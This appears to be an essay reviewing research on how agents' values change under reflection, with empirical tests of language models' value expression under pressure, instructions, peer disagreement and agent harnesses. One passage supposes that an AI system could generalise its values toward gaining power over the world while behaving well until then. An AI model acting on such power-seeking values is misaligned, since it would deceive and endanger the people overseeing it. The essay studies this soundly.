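According to Ngo, an agent that does this is trading simplicity against conservatism, which is his word for keeping the values and goals it already has. Suppose Ruth has ten rules about animals. The principle "cause no needless suffering" would replace eight of them but conflict with the other two. If each rule she has to keep costs her 1, and giving up a rule she believes in costs her d, her options are:

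- Keep all ten rules, at a cost of 10.
- Adopt the principle with two exceptions, at a cost of 3.
- Adopt the principle alone, at a cost of 1 + 2d.

She drops the exceptions only if d is less than 1, meaning that an exception bothers her more than giving up a rule does. Utilitarians seem to have a low d. Someone with a high d would keep the exceptions but would still stop using ten separate rules.

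Ngo worries that an AI system could simplify its values in a harmful direction. A system that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to value gaining power over the world. One that values obedience and human morality might instead come to value doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions, which sounds much better. He compares this to a politician who promises to govern well but only thinks seriously about what she wants to do with power after she has won. If he is right, an agent could behave well for a long time because it had not yet had to work out what its values had in common.

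He also describes the opposite process, value concretization, in which broad values become narrow. Someone may start out wanting to do good in general and end up caring mainly about one cause. An AI system that values resources might come to value only money if money is the only resource in its training. So reflection and experience needn't push every agent towards broad principles.

One objection is that agents don't need a general procedure for resolving conflicts. Ruth can go with whichever value feels stronger that evening, as most people do. In the example above, she has no reason to simplify if extra rules are no burden to her. Ngo replies that unsystematic values often give no clear answer in new situations, which makes deciding slow and difficult. That is a reason to simplify some values, but a person who loves her brother doesn't have to start loving him as an instance of humanity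 because she has learned some sociology.

Another objection is that people may systematize what they say more than what they do, as ethics professors seem to have done with eating meat. Some self-described utilitarians may likewise talk like utilitarians but have the same mixture of motives as most people.

Ngo points out that people rarely feel an urge to systematize their taste in food, and he expects AI systems to systematize less than people do. His theory rests on examples rather than measurements, so it is best treated as one plausible way for values to change under reflection. It also makes "failing under reflection" harder to define. For example, a utilitarian may think she has finally understood her concern for others, while her old friends think she has lost that concern.

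### Whether an agent could learn its way to human values

If reflection can lead agents away from human values, it might also lead some closer. A value learner is an agent that treats its knowledge of human values as incomplete and revises its goals as it learns more. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* argues that such an agent will arrive at human values if it starts close enough to them. Human values would then be an attractor, like the bottom of the hollow that the ball rolls back into.

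Let e be the agent's error, where 0 means its goals match human values perfectly. An agent with a small error is good at noticing and correcting its mistakes, while an agent with a large error makes "corrections" that take it further from them. Suppose each round of revision changes the error from e to 2e².

| Starting error | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
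| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 1.04 | 2.15 |

Agents whose error starts below 0.5 improve, and those that start above it get worse. The formula is invented, and nobody knows where the real boundary lies or how to measure the error. But it shows why developers might not need to get an agent's values exactly right on the first attempt.

Under the essay's three conditions, an agent must be willing to change its goals, it must care about what people want, and its revisions must make progress overall without taking it past the boundary. The first condition seems to conflict with goal preservation, and the essay accepts that an agent can't use its present goals to decide whether to replace them, because keeping them would always look best by the standard they set. An agent whose goal is "do what people would want on reflection" can avoid this problem by keeping that goal forever and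 changing only its opinion of what people would want.

The essay's own, more ambitious answer is that a constructed thing has the purpose its makers intended, so a sufficiently informed AI system could recognise that its goals were a faulty attempt at something else and correct them. This is not convincing by itself. Natural selection shaped people to pass on their genes, but people who use contraception don't usually think they are making a mistake. An agent can know what it was made for without caring about it. The essay does make caring a condition, but then the argument works only for agents that already have roughly the right values.

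Another difficulty is that the learner needs something definite to learn. If Ruth could reach different conclusions depending on which argument she hears first, her idealised values may not be a single target. The essay replies that the agent needs to know only a direction of improvement, not the endpoint. It admits that the agent could get stuck if the directions began to diverge.

The learner also has to interpret what people do. It may conclude from watching Ruth at dinner that she values eating chicken more than the welfare of chickens, and from listening to her that the reverse is true. It would have to decide whether the difference reflects weakness of will, a compromise or a wish to look good, and psychologists have not yet settled that question for people in general.

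### Values under pressure and instruction

Recent tests of language models give some idea of how values work in actual AI systems. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and developers usually train it further to give helpful answers. Its responses can seem to express values, whether or not it has values in the sense that Ruth does.

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They wrote 36 scenarios in which two of Schwartz's values conflict, and produced 1,440 questions from them. In one scenario, a dam would give one country control over its region but ruin ecosystems downstream. Another model, GPT-4o, rated how well each answer fitted a given value on a scale from 1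 to 6. Its ratings agreed with three human raters' about as well as the humans agreed with one another.

The models' priorities depended a lot on how the researchers asked. When the researchers moved from a general questionnaire to concrete conflicts, tradition became more important relative to other values in all ten models, by 0.78 points on average. The researchers then told the models that delay would cause "systemic failure" and that they must choose one side immediately. Under this pressure, tradition fell by 0.54 points on average. In all ten models, security rose, by an average of 0.58, and hedonism fell, by an average of 0.47.

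A simpler explanation for this apparent change in people's conduct under pressure is that being warned that systems are about to fail makes security more relevant. On Schwartz's theory, someone with a fixed ranking of values would also give more weight to security in an emergency. A fairer test would apply the same time pressure without mentioning any danger.

Models also changed their answers when the researchers assigned them a role. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the model expressed the value more when arguing for it than when neutral, and less when arguing against it. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to treat a single value as their supreme principle, that value came first every time, even if it was power or pleasure. A barrister's speech would change similarly if she switched clients, so these results are better evidence about obedience to instructions than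 about values.

Some answers were harder to change. The researchers asked the models to criticise each value, and scored the results from −2 for strong criticism to +2 for strong endorsement. Six values, including tradition and achievement, received negative scores in all ten models. Self-direction and universalism received no negative scores, and averaged 0.57 and 0.79. This is better evidence of stability, because the models still endorsed these values when asked to criticise them. Zhang and colleagues describe their account as strictly behavioural, so it doesn't show what inside the models produces this resistance.

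### Whether the preferences fit together

In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that language models have coherent preferences, and that larger models' preferences are more coherent. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this differently. If a model prefers one outcome to another, it should still prefer that outcome after the researchers improve it.

Researchers built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each, and checked whether a model chose the better versions at least as often as the worse ones. A single reversal on a ladder counted as a failure. Across 16 models and settings, the full order held in 59.5 per cent of cases on average.

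| Model | Order held, reasoning off | Order held, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

When the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. The inconsistency appeared when they compared these versions with something else. Ruth might similarly agree that two chickens' suffering is worse than one's and still weigh it inconsistently against her dinner.

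The test is so strict that a model can fail it by chance. If a model's true chance of choosing an outcome rises from 50 to 55 per cent between two steps, 20 independent choices at each step will still show a fall about 32 per cent of the time. Ajayi and colleagues report that most models almost always made the same choice at a given step, so chance probably doesn't explain most of the reversals. But the experiment tested only models. People were far from consistent about hard kidney cases and might do badly on these ladders too.

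Letting the GPT-5.4 models reason before they answered made them much more coherent, as we would expect of people on the stable-values view. But it helped Opus and Nemotron only a little, and GLM became less coherent. Size didn't reliably help either, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both settings. The models reasoned about one choice at a time. Nobody asked them to look back over their choices, find the conflicts and decide what to revise, which would be closer to reflective equilibrium.

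### Giving way to other people's opinions

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told a model that it had previously answered yes or no to a question and that a certain share of its ten peers disagreed. They then asked for its final answer, 30 times for each combination. The main model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now old. The table gives the share of peers who had to disagree before it changed its answer to questions about green energy at least half the time. The last column averages the shares for switching from yes to no and from no to yes.

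| Type of question | From yes to no | From no to yes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 85% | 63% | 74% |
| Beliefs | 69% | 68% | 69% |
| Attitudes | 63% | 93% | 78% |
| Opinions | 80% | 62% | 71% |
| Intentions | 77% | 84% | 80% |

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert conclude that values are the hardest to shift when the model starts from yes and the easiest when it starts from no. But the same pattern would appear if the model simply tended to answer yes when asked whether it values green energy. Averaging the two directions roughly removes the effect of that tendency, and values then rank third out of five in how hard they are to shift.

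The model showed something like the two resting points of the cusp model. When between 15 and 63 per cent of its peers said yes to a question about values, it usually kept whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it, and it switched fairly suddenly once disagreement reached a certain level. However, it never had its own reasons for the assigned answer, so the experiment measures how firmly it sticks to a sentence in the prompt.

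GPT-4o mini, which answered only some of the questions, changed its answer when 40 to 50 per cent of its peers disagreed. It would therefore sometimes abandon an answer that most of its peers shared, so this is hard to describe as giving way to a majority. Newer models may behave differently.

### What models say and what they do as agents

People's answers to imaginary dilemmas often fail to predict what they do when the choice seems real. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looks for a similar gap in AI systems. In each of its 4,335 tasks, an AI agent has to use software tools and two values conflict, but the task doesn't mention the conflict. Psychologists checked the tasks, and another model scored what each agent did.

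The researchers gave four models matching items both as multiple-choice questions and as tasks, and found that the same model had different priorities in the two formats. This resembles the gap between Ruth's speech and her dinner. But multiple-choice answers and long tasks have to be scored differently, which may explain some of the difference.

A stronger result came from keeping the model and the tasks the same and changing only the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked conformity seventh among Schwartz's ten values in a simple harness and second in one called OpenClaw. The same change could also have opposite effects on different models. A harness called Codex reduced GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 5.96 to 3.29 but raised Kimi K2.5's from 4.18 to 7.67. We therefore can't predict the effect of a harness without knowing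 which model will use it.

Within a single harness, the 14 models tested had a lot in common. Thirteen ranked privacy last or second to last among 14 everyday values, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked it twelfth. The same 13 models put honesty and humility, which the personality test treats as one trait, in the bottom two of six traits, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 put it second. So the models have regular tendencies, although these may not hold in a different harness.

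### When a change of output is a change of value

None of these experiments changed the models themselves, because a language model's weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same while it answers questions. If Gemini changes its answer because nine imaginary peers disagree, the next person to ask the question still gets the same model. Ruth, however, remembers Friday's dinner, and it may have changed her slightly by Saturday.

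Whether the models' values changed therefore depends on where we think those values are. If they are in the weights, the experiments revealed existing tendencies without changing them. But if they belong to the whole system, including its instructions and harness, they changed whenever the researchers changed the prompt. The second view makes sense when we want to predict what a particular system will do. But if values can change with every prompt, "value" no longer means a general standard that guides conduct across many situations.

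A model's output can also change while all its standards stay the same. New facts may make a different value relevant, as the threat of systemic failure did. The model may be playing a role, following an instruction or choosing between two options it rates almost equally. People do these things too, but we can usually ask a person later, in another setting, whether she meant it. A model's later answer is less informative, because it may depend on the question's wording just as much as the first answer did.

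A better test would begin with a model that favours a value such as honesty across many unrelated tasks, harnesses and wordings. Researchers could have it examine the conflicts among its own past choices, train it on its conclusions, and then repeat the original tasks without mentioning honesty. If it had become less honest in most of them, we would have much better reason to think that reflection had changed a value. Researchers would also need to train a second copy of the original model on equally long reasoning about something unrelated, since further training on any subject can change a model's behaviour.
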